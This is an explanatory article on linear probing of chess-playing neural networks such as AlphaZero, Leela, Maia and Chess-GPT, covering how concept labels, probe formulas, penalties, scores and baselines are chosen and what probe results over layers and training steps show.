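# Linear probing of chess concepts in neural networks of different sizes, and what low probe scores show

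## Chess networks, their activations and the idea of a linear probe

Linear probing is a method for finding out what a neural network represents internally. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs whose properties are known and records the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Without changing the network, the researcher then fits a simple linear formula to predict one of those properties from the recorded numbers. If the formula also works on new inputs, the property is, in some sense, readable inside the network.

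Chess suits linear probing because players have already named many of the features that matter in a position, such as pins, forks and passed pawns, and a short program can detect most of them. In this field, a concept is any function that gives each position a yes-or-no label or a value. The definition comes from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an early and much-copied study of DeepMind's self-taught chess program. The paper's simplest example is the bishop pair, which is 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Chess networks also come in many sizes. Engine networks are trained to play or evaluate positions as well as possible, while human-imitation networks are trained to predict the moves people play, including their mistakes.

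### From a board to activations

A network works only on numbers, so a position must first be converted into them. AlphaZero's input is a stack of 8×8 grids. Twelve of them record the pieces, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Other grids record the side to move, castling rights, repetitions and move counters. The current position alone takes 21 grids. The version that McGrath and colleagues mainly studied also includes the seven preceding positions, for a total of 119 grids, or 7,616 numbers.

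Other networks receive the same information in a different format. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, now uses networks that receive 64 lists of numbers, one per square. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes lists of 112 numbers, 96 of which record what stood on the square in the current position and the seven before it. The networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) receive a line of 77 characters that describes the position. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained Chess-GPT, a small language model, on game records. Unlike the other networks, it receives the moves as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a description of the board.

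The network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and then applies a non-linear step, which in AlphaZero replaces negative results with zero. The outputs are that layer's activations for that position. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same for every position, while the activations change with the position. AlphaZero has 20 such layers, each a block of two smaller ones, and each block outputs 256 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board, or 16,384 activations in total.

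Most chess networks are either convolutional networks or transformers. In a convolutional network such as AlphaZero, each step combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a rook on a1 takes several steps to reach a8. Monroe and Chalmers argue that this suits chess poorly because so many pieces act at long range. A transformer uses attention, which lets any square draw on any other within a single layer. Attention heads are the units that move information between squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that 78 of the 360 heads in one Leela transformer follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook.

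In both designs, a layer adds its output to its input. In a transformer, the running sum is called the residual stream, and researchers usually attach probes to it.

### From activations to a move

The last part of a chess network turns activations into outputs. A policy head produces a probability for each move, and a value head estimates the result of the game. In the Leela transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied, the policy head scores all 64×64 pairs of starting and destination squares, removes the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) explains that Leela's policy head learns to reproduce how often a search visited each move, and its value head learns from game outcomes.

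That search is a separate procedure that explores many continuations, using the network's policy head to suggest moves and its value head to score the resulting positions. Probing studies leave it out, although much of an engine's playing strength comes from it. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero's policy head alone reached a rating of 1777 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, where higher is stronger. With a modest search of 400 simulations, it reached 2470. For Leela, the ratings were 2292 and 2858. An engine may therefore handle a tactic well through search even if its network's activations contain little information about it.

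Not every network has both heads. The main networks of Ruoss and colleagues take a position and one candidate move, and estimate the chance of winning after that move. A program tries every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. Chess-GPT outputs probabilities for the next character of text. Stockfish, usually the strongest engine, relies on a conventional search and uses a small network only to evaluate positions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) describes that network's input as tens of thousands of hand-picked features, only a few of which are active at a time.

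*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that imitates human play. It takes the position and both players' ratings, and predicts the move a person of the given rating would make. A third, auxiliary head learns to list the legal moves and to say which piece the person moved, what it captured and whether it gave check. This matters when probing Maia-2 for possible captures, because they can almost be read off a list of legal moves.

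### The networks side by side

The table lists the networks that matter for the rest of the subject. Width means the number of activations per square, or per token (one item of the input sequence) in networks that do not work square by square. A dash means the figure has no firm source. The sizes of the newest networks come from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), and the details of Maia-2's interior come from *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

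| Network | Type | Training goal | Parameters | Layers | Width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Convolutional | Match its own search and predict results, from self-play | 27.6M (2020 version) | 20 blocks | 256 | McGrath and colleagues; Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, T30 series | Convolutional, like AlphaZero | As AlphaZero | – | – | – | Jenner and colleagues (type only) |
| Leela, later convolutional network | Convolutional | As AlphaZero | 195M | 40 | 512 | Monroe and colleagues |
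| Leela, T82 | Transformer | Match a search and predict results, from an earlier network's games | 109M | 15 | 768 | Jenner and colleagues |
| Leela-CF | Transformer | As T82 | 191M | 15 | 1,024 | Monroe and colleagues |
| Stockfish's evaluation network | Small, built on hand-picked features | Evaluate positions for a search | – | – | – | Litman |
| Searchless transformers | Transformer | Predict Stockfish 16's value for each move | 9M; 136M; 270M | 8; 8; 16 | 256; 1,024; 1,024 | Ruoss and colleagues |
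| Chess-GPT | Transformer (language model) | Predict the next character of a game record | 25M; 50M | 8; 16 | 512 | Karvonen |
| Maia-2 | Convolutional layers, then a transformer | Predict human moves at a given rating | 23M | 2 transformer blocks | 1,024 | Monroe and colleagues; Jiao and colleagues |
| Maia-3 | Transformer | Predict human moves at a given rating | 5M; 23M; 79M | 8 | 256; 512; 1,024 | Monroe and colleagues |

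The table's parameter count for AlphaZero belongs to a version from 2020, which may not be the exact network that McGrath and colleagues probed. The table lists Leela's T82 as a transformer because Jenner and colleagues worked directly on its attention heads, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also describes a 15-layer transformer. Ruoss and colleagues call T82 a convolutional network, but they were writing when its design was largely undocumented.

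"Size" means different things from row to row. The three Maia-3 networks all have eight layers and differ in width, while the two Chess-GPT networks have the same width and differ in depth. Among the searchless transformers, the increase from 9 to 136 million parameters comes entirely from width, and the increase from 136 to 270 million entirely from depth. The parameter count also doesn't determine how many activations a probe can use. The smallest Maia-3 has 256 activations on each of 64 squares, or 16,384 per layer, the same number as AlphaZero. Chess-GPT has up to ten times as many parameters as the smallest Maia-3, but a probe on it uses 512 activations at each character.

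### A linear probe in two dimensions

One concept that Jiao and colleagues used is whether the side to move has a legal move that captures the opponent's queen. If a layer had only two activations, we could plot each position as a dot on a sheet of paper, with the first activation giving its distance across and the second its height. We could then colour the dot red if the queen can be captured and blue if it cannot.

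A linear probe is a straight line drawn across this sheet. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, a position with activations 2 and 1 has a total of 2, so the output is yes. A position with activations 0.5 and 1 has a total of −1, so the output is no. Fitting the probe means finding the line that best separates the red dots from the blue dots. If a line separates them perfectly, the concept is linearly separable in that layer. A real layer has thousands of activations, so the sheet becomes a space with thousands of dimensions and the line becomes a flat boundary, but the probe still computes the same kind of weighted sum.

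The dots may also form a pattern that no straight line can separate. Suppose the red dots are in two opposite corners of the sheet and the blue dots are in the other two. The rule is easy to see, but even the best straight line puts one corner on the wrong side.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016 to track how separable the classes are from layer to layer. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors. A user supplies examples of a concept, a linear classifier separates their activations from those of other examples, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept. Kim, McGrath and other researchers later applied the approach to chess, fitting probes for well over a hundred concepts at each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks and at many points during training.

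### The board already contains every concept

Probing a chess network for concepts is somewhat puzzling, because a concept is a function of the position, which is the network's input. For example, the input alone determines whether White can take Black's queen, without any computation by the network.

Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information between two quantities, written I, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. When each layer depends only on the layer before it, the data processing inequality says that mutual information can never rise along the chain. For a concept C,

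I(C; board) ≥ I(C; layer 1) ≥ I(C; layer 2) ≥ …

McGrath and colleagues point out that a network can lose information about a concept but cannot create it. For example, if a yes/no concept holds in half of all positions, the board carries one bit of information about it, and no later layer can carry more. A later layer can carry less, because when two different positions produce identical activations, the difference between them is lost.

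A layer can change how hard the information is to extract. For example, four positions might differ only in where a white rook and a black queen stand. The rook is on a1 or h1, the queen is on a8 or h8, both files are otherwise empty, and no other white piece attacks the queen. With White to move, the rook can take the queen when they share a file, which happens in two of the four positions. A linear probe on the raw board has one weight for each piece on each square. To classify all four positions correctly, its totals must be above zero for a1 with a8 and h1 with h8, and below zero for a1 with h8 and h1 with a8. But the first two totals have the same sum as the last two, because each pair uses each rook and queen weight once. So no choice of weights works, for the same reason as with the four corners of the sheet.

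One layer of computation is enough to fix this. If one activation is large only when the rook is on a1 and the queen is on a8, and another only when they are on h1 and h8, the sum of the two gives the answer. The layer adds no information, but a linear probe can now easily read a concept that it couldn't read before. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted picture, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to someone who can only look at it.

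Chess-GPT's input is a game record that completely determines the position, so the information is present from the start. Karvonen's best linear probes on the trained 16-layer network correctly identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time. On a copy with random weights, the figure was 74.7%, which is less impressive than it looks because many squares are empty or easy to guess. The difference between the two scores is due to training. A probe score therefore measures how easily a very simple model can extract a concept from the activations, and it is hard to interpret without a baseline from an untrained network or the raw board.

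A high score over a low baseline is fairly easy to interpret, but a low score has several possible explanations. The network may never have computed the concept, or may have discarded it before the probed layer. It may encode the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Or it may encode the concept linearly, and the score may be low because of a problem with the probe, the labels or the choice of positions.

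## How a probe is built, fitted and scored

To score a probe, a researcher has to define the labels, decide which activations to give the probe, choose a formula and a penalty, collect positions, and find a baseline for comparison. Each of these choices can raise or lower the score even when the network stays the same.

### Where the labels come from

McGrath and colleagues needed labels for the positions of 100,000 games, too many to label by hand. They took 93 of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine whose evaluation was still a hand-written formula. The formula combines scores for material, pawn structure, mobility, king safety, threats, space and several other features into a total. Many terms have one value for White, one for Black and one for the difference. Each also has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a blend of the two that depends on the phase of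 the game.

These labels mix facts with judgements. The threats term depends on which pieces are under attack and on how many points Stockfish's programmers gave each kind of attack. If a network represents every attack but weighs them differently than Stockfish does, a probe for the term can score poorly. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would give different values for the same positions.

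Stockfish's values must also be converted to the point of view of the side to move, because AlphaZero always receives the board from that side, while a Stockfish value of +1.5 means that White is better, whoever is to move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which applies the same terms to Leela, describes the conversion. When Black is to move, Black's terms become "mine", White's become "opponent", and every value changes sign. Without this step, a probe would have to reverse its answer depending on the side to move. A weighted sum cannot do that, so the labelling convention alone can make an easy linear concept unreadable to a linear probe.

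McGrath and colleagues also wrote short programs for 116 concepts, including pins, forks, open files and passed pawns. The Stockfish terms bring the total to 209. Each concept has a separate probe at each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks, so a single snapshot of the network requires 4,180 probes.

Rules like these are objective, but their wording matters. The paper describes a doubled pawn as a file with "one or more pawns" of one colour, which is true in almost every position. The program presumably checks for two or more. Eight of the 116 concepts record whether the next move of the game was a capture on a given square. Two players can reach the same position and choose different moves, so the position doesn't determine these labels and no network could predict them perfectly.

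For Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues used 172 yes/no concepts, all computed from the current board by fixed rules. They left out anything that needs search, so the set does not cover planning several moves ahead. A piece counts as under threat if it has more attackers than defenders. This rule, applied to each square for each player, produces 128 of the 172 concepts, so it accounts for about three-quarters of an average over all of them.

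The rule ignores what the pieces are worth. If a pawn attacks a queen that has one defender, attackers and defenders are equal in number, so the label is no, even though taking the queen easily wins material. If a rook and a queen attack a pawn that another pawn defends, the label is yes, even though the capture usually loses material.

Studies can also use the same name for different rules. McGrath and colleagues define a bishop pair as one light-squared and one dark-squared bishop, while Jiao and colleagues define it as exactly two bishops. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated part of the AlphaZero study on openly available Leela networks. They describe the concept "has mate threat" as "Checkmate is available". In the AlphaZero study, it means that the opponent could give mate if they were the one to move.

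Strategic ideas such as control of the centre are harder to reduce to a rule. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts chose to illustrate strategic themes. The six included knight outposts, centre control, and open files and diagonals. For the same study, experts rated above 2200 annotated 240 positions, 40 per theme, from Chess960, a variant in which the back-rank pieces start in a random arrangement.

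Each position is labelled with the theme an expert picked it for, but it may contain other themes too. A position chosen for its knight outpost may also have an open file, and could then be wrongly used as a negative example for open files. Lomasov and colleagues excluded overlapping themes, which should reduce the problem. Some of the remaining themes, such as the advance of the a-, b- and c-pawns, describe a plan more than a feature of the board.

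### Which activations the probe reads

McGrath and colleagues gave each probe all 16,384 numbers that a block outputs, as one flat list with a separate weight for each number. This keeps all the information in the block's output, but the probe treats the same activation on two squares as two unrelated inputs. For example, if one of the 256 numbers for each square is large whenever the piece on that square is a queen that can be captured, the probe has to learn a separate weight for each of the 64 squares, and it will learn little about squares where this rarely happens.

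Averaging over the squares would leave only 256 numbers, and a single weight would be enough for this concept. But the average would be the same wherever the queen stood, so a probe could no longer detect whether the piece on e4 was under attack.

Jiao and colleagues also average, but over tokens instead of squares. Maia-2's convolutional layers turn the board into eight 8×8 maps, and the network converts each whole map into a token of 1,024 numbers. The probe's input is the average of the eight tokens. Because every token covers the whole board, the average can keep information about individual squares. It evidently does, since the mean accuracy over all 172 concepts is about 96%, which would be impossible if the 128 single-square concepts scored badly.

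Averaging the eight tokens loses the differences between them. This probably matters little after the last transformer block, because Maia-2 itself averages the tokens before its policy head uses them. It could matter more after the first block, since the second block can still treat the tokens separately.

A probe can also read a single square, which in AlphaZero means 256 numbers. This suits questions about that square, and the same weights can be used for every square, so each position supplies up to 64 training examples. The drawback is that this relies on the activations at a square describing that square. McGrath and colleagues found that in the first layer they mostly reflect pieces on or next to the square. In later layers the link is looser. One activation at e4 begins as a detector for a central bishop and ends up responding to a knight on c3 that attacks e4. In the early blocks,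 a single-square probe also misses a rook at the far end of the file, because that information has not yet reached the square.

Lomasov and colleagues probed the 270-million-parameter version of Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformer. Each layer has 79 tokens of 1,024 numbers, and the linear probes read only the token from which the network produces its output. This suits finding out what reaches the output, but it leaves out information held in the other 78 tokens. The network's input is a position together with one candidate move, and the researchers recorded activations for the move it rated highest. A probe for central pawn play could therefore succeed partly because the move itself is a central pawn move.

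The choice of layer also matters. McGrath and colleagues could probe every block, but Stockfish's newer neural network is harder to probe. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) explain that the board is still easy to recover after the network's first layer, while deeper in, the computation splits into eight branches according to the number of pieces. They probed only the second layer as a compromise.

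### The formulas and the penalty

Let z be the list of activations and w an equally long list of weights. For a concept with continuous values, a linear probe predicts

g(z) = w·z + b

Here w·z is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is the constant. For a yes/no concept, the probe passes this total through the logistic function σ:

g(z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function turns any total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the concept holds. The two-activation probe in the previous section had totals of 2 and −1, which become 0.88 and 0.27. The probe predicts that the concept holds when this number is above 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is above zero, so the boundary stays flat.

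Fitting means finding the weights and the constant that make the following sum as small as possible over N training positions with labels c:

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

The first part is the average squared error. McGrath et al. use it for yes/no concepts as well, while Jiao et al. and Lomasov et al. use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct answer. The two measures differ most on confident mistakes. If a concept holds and the probe gives it a probability of 0.01, the squared error is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The cross-entropy is 4.6 and keeps growing as the probability falls.

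The second part of the sum is a penalty, with strength λ, to prevent overfitting, in which a probe fits accidents of the training positions that do not carry over to new ones. When there are at least as many activations as positions, a linear probe can generally fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Lomasov and colleagues ran one experiment on the 240 Chess960 positions alone. Holding back a fifth of them for testing leaves 192 training positions for 1,024 activations, so a perfect fit to the training data would not be evidence that the activations encode the concept.

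A penalty on absolute weights also sets most of the weights to zero. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to zero lowers this penalty by 0.01λ. A penalty on squared weights would fall by only 0.0001λ, so the weight would probably stay. The absolute penalty therefore tends to produce a sparse probe, which reads a concept from relatively few activations. A sparse probe is easier to inspect, but it can do badly on a concept spread over many activations. Pálsson and Björnsson use the squared penalty, known as ridge, which keeps many small weights.

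If λ is too large, every weight goes to zero, and if it is too small, the probe overfits. Researchers usually fit a probe at several values of λ, keep the one that does best on a validation set, and score it on a separate test set. Hammersborg and Strümke tried two values and used the same held-out positions to pick the better one and report its score. This biases the result upwards, though probably not by much with only two values. The same λ also penalises a probe less when the network's activations are larger. If one network's activations are ten times larger than another's, its probe needs weights only a tenth as large, and the penalty is correspondingly lighter.

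Lomasov and colleagues fit a second kind of linear probe, which they call a concept vector and which has no constant. They take pairs of positions, one with the concept and one without, and look for weights that give the first a higher total than the second. The quantity to minimise, as printed in the paper, is smallest when all weights are zero, so the result must depend on when the fitting stops or on a further constraint.

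Without a constant, a probe has no threshold for classifying a position, so its natural score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Ranking pairs is easier than classifying single positions. If the totals of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that classifies 80% of positions correctly will rank about 88% of pairs correctly. A concept vector can therefore score higher than a logistic probe without capturing more information.

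### Choosing the positions

McGrath and colleagues sampled 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. They computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for every position and removed duplicate positions. Otherwise, a common opening position could appear in both the training and test sets, and a probe could score well by memorising it. For concepts with continuous values, they then drew 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing.

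For yes/no concepts, half the positions had the concept and half did not. Some concepts were too rare to fill a balanced set of 100,000 positions, and the smallest training set had 50,363. All the probes used positions from this fixed collection of human games, not from AlphaZero's own games, which change in character as it trains. A change in score between two stages of training must therefore come from a change in the network's activations.

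One remaining weakness is that the researchers divided the data by position, not by game, so when two positions are one move apart, one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. This should seldom happen with a common concept, because the sample is a small part of all the positions available. For a rare concept, the sample has to use a large share of the positive examples, so many test positions may closely resemble training positions.

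The other studies used smaller or larger collections, as the table shows. A dash in the table means the figure has no firm source. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into five parts, fits the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set.

| Study | Activations per probe | Penalty | Strengths tried | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
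| McGrath and colleagues | 16,384 | Absolute weights | 0.003, 0.006, 0.01 for continuous values; 0.01, 0.1 for yes/no | Up to 100,000 for training |
| Hammersborg and Strümke | A whole block | Absolute weights | 0.001, 0.01 | – |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,024 | Absolute weights | Five settings from 0.01 to 100 | Up to 10,000, balanced; 70% training, 10% validation, 20% test |
| Lomasov and colleagues | 1,024 | Absolute weights | – | Drawn from 1,500 standard and 240 Chess960 positions; five-fold |
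| Pálsson and Björnsson | The second layer | Squared weights | Ten settings from 0.01 to 1,000 | 1 million; five-fold |

### From predictions to a score

For continuous values, the usual score is r², the coefficient of determination. It compares the probe's squared errors on the test positions with those of a trivial rule that always predicts the average value:

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g(z))² / Σ (c − average of c)²

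Suppose the difference in pawns in four positions is −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1. Its squared errors add up to 2. The average difference is 0, so always predicting the average gives squared errors that add up to 8, and r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that gets a negative score. Because r² measures errors relative to how much the concept varies, errors of the same size give a lower score for a concept that varies little between positions.

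For yes/no concepts, McGrath and colleagues use chance-corrected accuracy:

s = 2 × accuracy − 1

The printed formula omits the division by the number of test positions needed to get an accuracy. On 10,000 balanced test positions, a probe with 9,000 correct answers has an accuracy of 0.9 and a corrected score of 0.8. Guessing gives about 5,000 correct answers and a score of about 0. With this many positions, the standard error of the 0.8 score is 0.006, so the random choice of test positions barely affects the score.

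The correction works only if the classes are balanced. If the concept holds in 2% of the 10,000 positions, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 9,800 times without using the activations. Its accuracy is 98%, and the formula gives it a corrected score of 0.96. Averaging the accuracy on the two classes instead gives 50%, because the probe scores 100% on the negatives and 0% on the positives, and the corrected score is then 0.

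However, a score on balanced data does not show how often the probe's yes answers would be correct in ordinary games. Suppose the probe with a score of 0.8 is wrong on 10% of each class, and a researcher applies it to the unbalanced set. It finds 180 of the 200 positives but also answers yes for 980 of the 9,800 negatives, so only about 16% of its yes answers are correct. The score is still a valid measure of how well the activations separate the two classes, but the probe is a poor detector on this set.

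McGrath and colleagues scaled the accuracy so that readers could compare yes/no concepts directly with continuous ones. Both scores are 0 for no information and 1 for perfect predictions, but they differ in between. If we code the answers of the probe that scored 0.8 as 0 and 1 and compute r² from them, the average squared error is 0.1 and the variance of the labels is 0.25, so r² is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6. A continuous concept with a lower score than a yes/no concept is therefore not necessarily harder to read.

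### What to compare a score with

Even on balanced data, a probe can get part of its score by detecting something simpler than the concept. For example, the enemy queen can be captured only if it is still on the board. If 30% of the negative positions have no enemy queen, the rule "yes if there is an enemy queen" gets all the positives and 30% of the negatives right. This rule has an accuracy of 65% and a corrected score of 0.3, but uses no information about attacks.

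McGrath and colleagues fit the same kind of probe to AlphaZero's input as a baseline. On the raw board, a linear probe can easily read whether there is a queen, and it can learn that queens are in more danger on some squares than on others. If a later layer scores 0.8, the network has made much more of the concept linearly readable if the raw board scores 0.3, but only slightly more if the raw board already scores 0.78.

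The comparison slightly favours the layer, because a block has more than twice as many numbers as the input. Even with random weights, a network's layers combine pieces in ways that the raw board does not, and some of these combinations will help the probe by chance. Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the score comes from this. If the untrained network scores 0.2, training accounts for most of the 0.8, but if it scores 0.75, we can infer very little from the 0.8 about what the network has learned. A wider network has more random combinations, so a comparison of network sizes needs an untrained baseline for each size.

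Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether probe scores could predict how much playing strength a concept is worth, and report that using an untrained network as a baseline did not help. Across six concepts, the correlation for their linear probe was 0.69 with the plain score and 0.64 after subtracting the untrained network's score. This suggests that the baseline does not help to judge a concept's importance, but researchers may still need it to tell what training contributed.

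Random labels check for a different problem, information leaking from the training set to the test set. McGrath and colleagues replaced the concept with a random number for each position, and Hammersborg and Strümke used a set of positions with random labels. Nothing in a new position predicts its random label, so the probe should score about 0. If it scores 0.3, there is a leak, perhaps through duplicate positions, and the 0.8 is suspect too. A score of 0 is evidence against a leak, but it does not show how much of the 0.8 comes from memorised patterns that recur in the test set.

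Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for that kind of memorising. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps that tag wherever it appears. The probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by identifying the word and applying the tag learned for it in training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

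A linear probe on ELMo reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which has arbitrary labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network's high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on arbitrary labels.

Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison with an untrained network. Linear probes were 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained version, but their selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words, while the trained layer gave its probe information about the words' grammatical role.

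Whole chess positions rarely repeat, so a control task for chess has to use a feature that does, such as the square of the enemy queen. A researcher could flip a coin for each of the 64 squares and label each position with the result for the queen's square. If the control score is 0.1, the probe gains little by memorising squares, which makes the 0.8 for the real concept more convincing. Memorising squares might explain much of that 0.8 if the control score is 0.7.

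It might also explain very little, because a linear probe on the raw board could solve this control perfectly, with one weight per queen square, whether or not it relied on the queen's square for the real concept. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make a related objection to the original control tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best solution is to memorise each word's tag, which makes the control task quite unlike the real one.

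Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes them in its survey of interpretability methods. Some newer versions target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes might have scored well merely by detecting how far a language model had got in its reasoning, so one control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same stage. A control probe can still learn how often each stage leads to success, but not which individual cases succeed. The real probes beat this control in all 50 comparisons.

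To apply the same method to the queen, a researcher could group positions by the queen's square and shuffle the labels within each group. A probe fitted to the shuffled labels could learn only how often a queen on each square is in danger. If it scored 0.3 and the probe fitted to the true labels scored 0.8, the difference of 0.5 would have to come from something other than the queen's square.

These baselines help show whether a high score means much. To interpret a low score, it also helps to know how high the score could have been. Pálsson and Björnsson describe estimating this upper bound by training a separate model to predict the concept directly from the board. They warn that this takes a lot of resources and may need about as much data as the original network. If the separate model scores 0.99 and the linear probe 0.3, the label can be predicted from the position, and the low score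 is due to the layer or the probe. If the separate model also scores only 0.3, as could happen with captures that depend on a player's choice, the problem may be that the position doesn't determine the label.

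## How training and depth change the scores of self-play networks

A probe score applies to one layer of a network at one point in its training. McGrath and colleagues compared the scores of their AlphaZero probes across all 20 blocks and many points in training to find out how much layer and training time matter. The study circulated in 2021 and appeared in a journal in 2022.

### AlphaZero by layer and training step

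AlphaZero begins with random weights and learns only from games against itself. In each training step, a program adjusts the weights slightly, using 4,096 positions from recent games. Every 1,000 steps, the updated network replaces the one that generates new games. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and probed checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

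"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" plots each concept's probe scores over a grid of training steps and layers, called a what–when–where plot. Two edges of the grid serve as baselines, layer 0 (the raw board) and step 0 (the untrained network). If the score is low along both edges and high elsewhere, training must have made the concept easier to read.

In many of the plots, scores are low at the first layer and at the start of training, and they often stay low at every layer until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. From then on, scores rise steeply across the early layers and level off, typically after the tenth. For Stockfish's total score, the most accurate probe is at the tenth layer after a million steps.

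Probe scores can rise with depth even though layers cannot add information about a concept, because a layer can make existing information easier to extract with a linear formula. McGrath and colleagues refer to predictive V-information, which measures how much a predictor from a given family V can reduce uncertainty about a concept. This quantity cannot rise with depth if V includes every possible predictor, but it can if V includes only linear formulas, in which case it is proportional to the r² of the best one.

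Scores rise with depth partly because information spreads slowly through a convolutional network. Each of AlphaZero's blocks contains two convolutions, so information can travel two squares per block. Information about a rook on a1 may need four blocks to reach a8, although a square halfway up the file can receive information from both ends after two. A low score for a long-range concept in the first blocks may therefore mean only that the information has not travelled far enough. By the fourth block, every square can receive information from the whole board, so distance does not explain any gains between the fourth and tenth blocks. Those gains may come from the network combining simple features into more complex ones.

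McGrath and colleagues infer from the plateau that AlphaZero has finished computing most of these concepts about halfway through its blocks. The remaining blocks may choose a move or compute features outside the concept set.

Mate threats are an exception, because their score rises through the whole network. To detect one, a network has to find a checking move for the opponent and then rule out every king move, block and capture that could answer it, so extra layers plausibly keep helping.

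The probe for Stockfish's total score makes some large errors even at its best layer. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of test positions at the tenth layer, about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's value, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can leave out a half-finished exchange because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network may need to account for the recapture. If this hypothesis is right, the errors occur because AlphaZero's activations contain information about the exchange that Stockfish's formula lacks.

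The researchers also studied how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's own evaluation. At each checkpoint, they fitted a formula that predicts the output v of the value head from six of Stockfish's terms:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is the list of terms, w is the list of their weights, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A second version used only the differences in the number of each type of piece. The table combines these results with the probe results and with changes in AlphaZero's opening moves.

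| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to help predict the value head's output |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to help |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network comes to prefer common opening moves such as 1.e4 and 1.d4 |
| About 32,000 | Many probe scores begin to rise, and the weights on king safety, threats and mobility increase substantially |
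| After 100,000 | The later layers become worse at predicting a material score |
| 128,000 | The implied values of the pieces are close to the conventional ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. The network from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 steps in all 100 games, which he attributed mainly to better handling of material. The network from 64,000 steps then won 79 of 100 games against the one from 32,000 and lost one, and he saw the main improvement in king safety. Material also became useful for predicting the value head's output before king safety did.

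A second training run, from different random starting weights, produced similar probe scores. This agreement is informative because AlphaZero's runs can play very differently. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, two of four runs gave the reply 3...Nf6 a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave 3...a6 more than 85%. But probe scores from two runs are too few to show whether small differences in when the network learns each concept are more than chance.

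### Scores that stay low and scores that fall

Some concepts, many of them about pawns, score low at every layer and every checkpoint. The choice of layer cannot explain these low scores, because the probes cover every layer, but every other explanation is still possible.

For other concepts, scores in well-trained networks peak in the early layers and fall in later ones. These concepts are Stockfish's threats term, its imbalance term (a correction to the material count for particular combinations of pieces), and the difference in piece count. The threats score also rises and then falls over training, as AlphaZero gets stronger.

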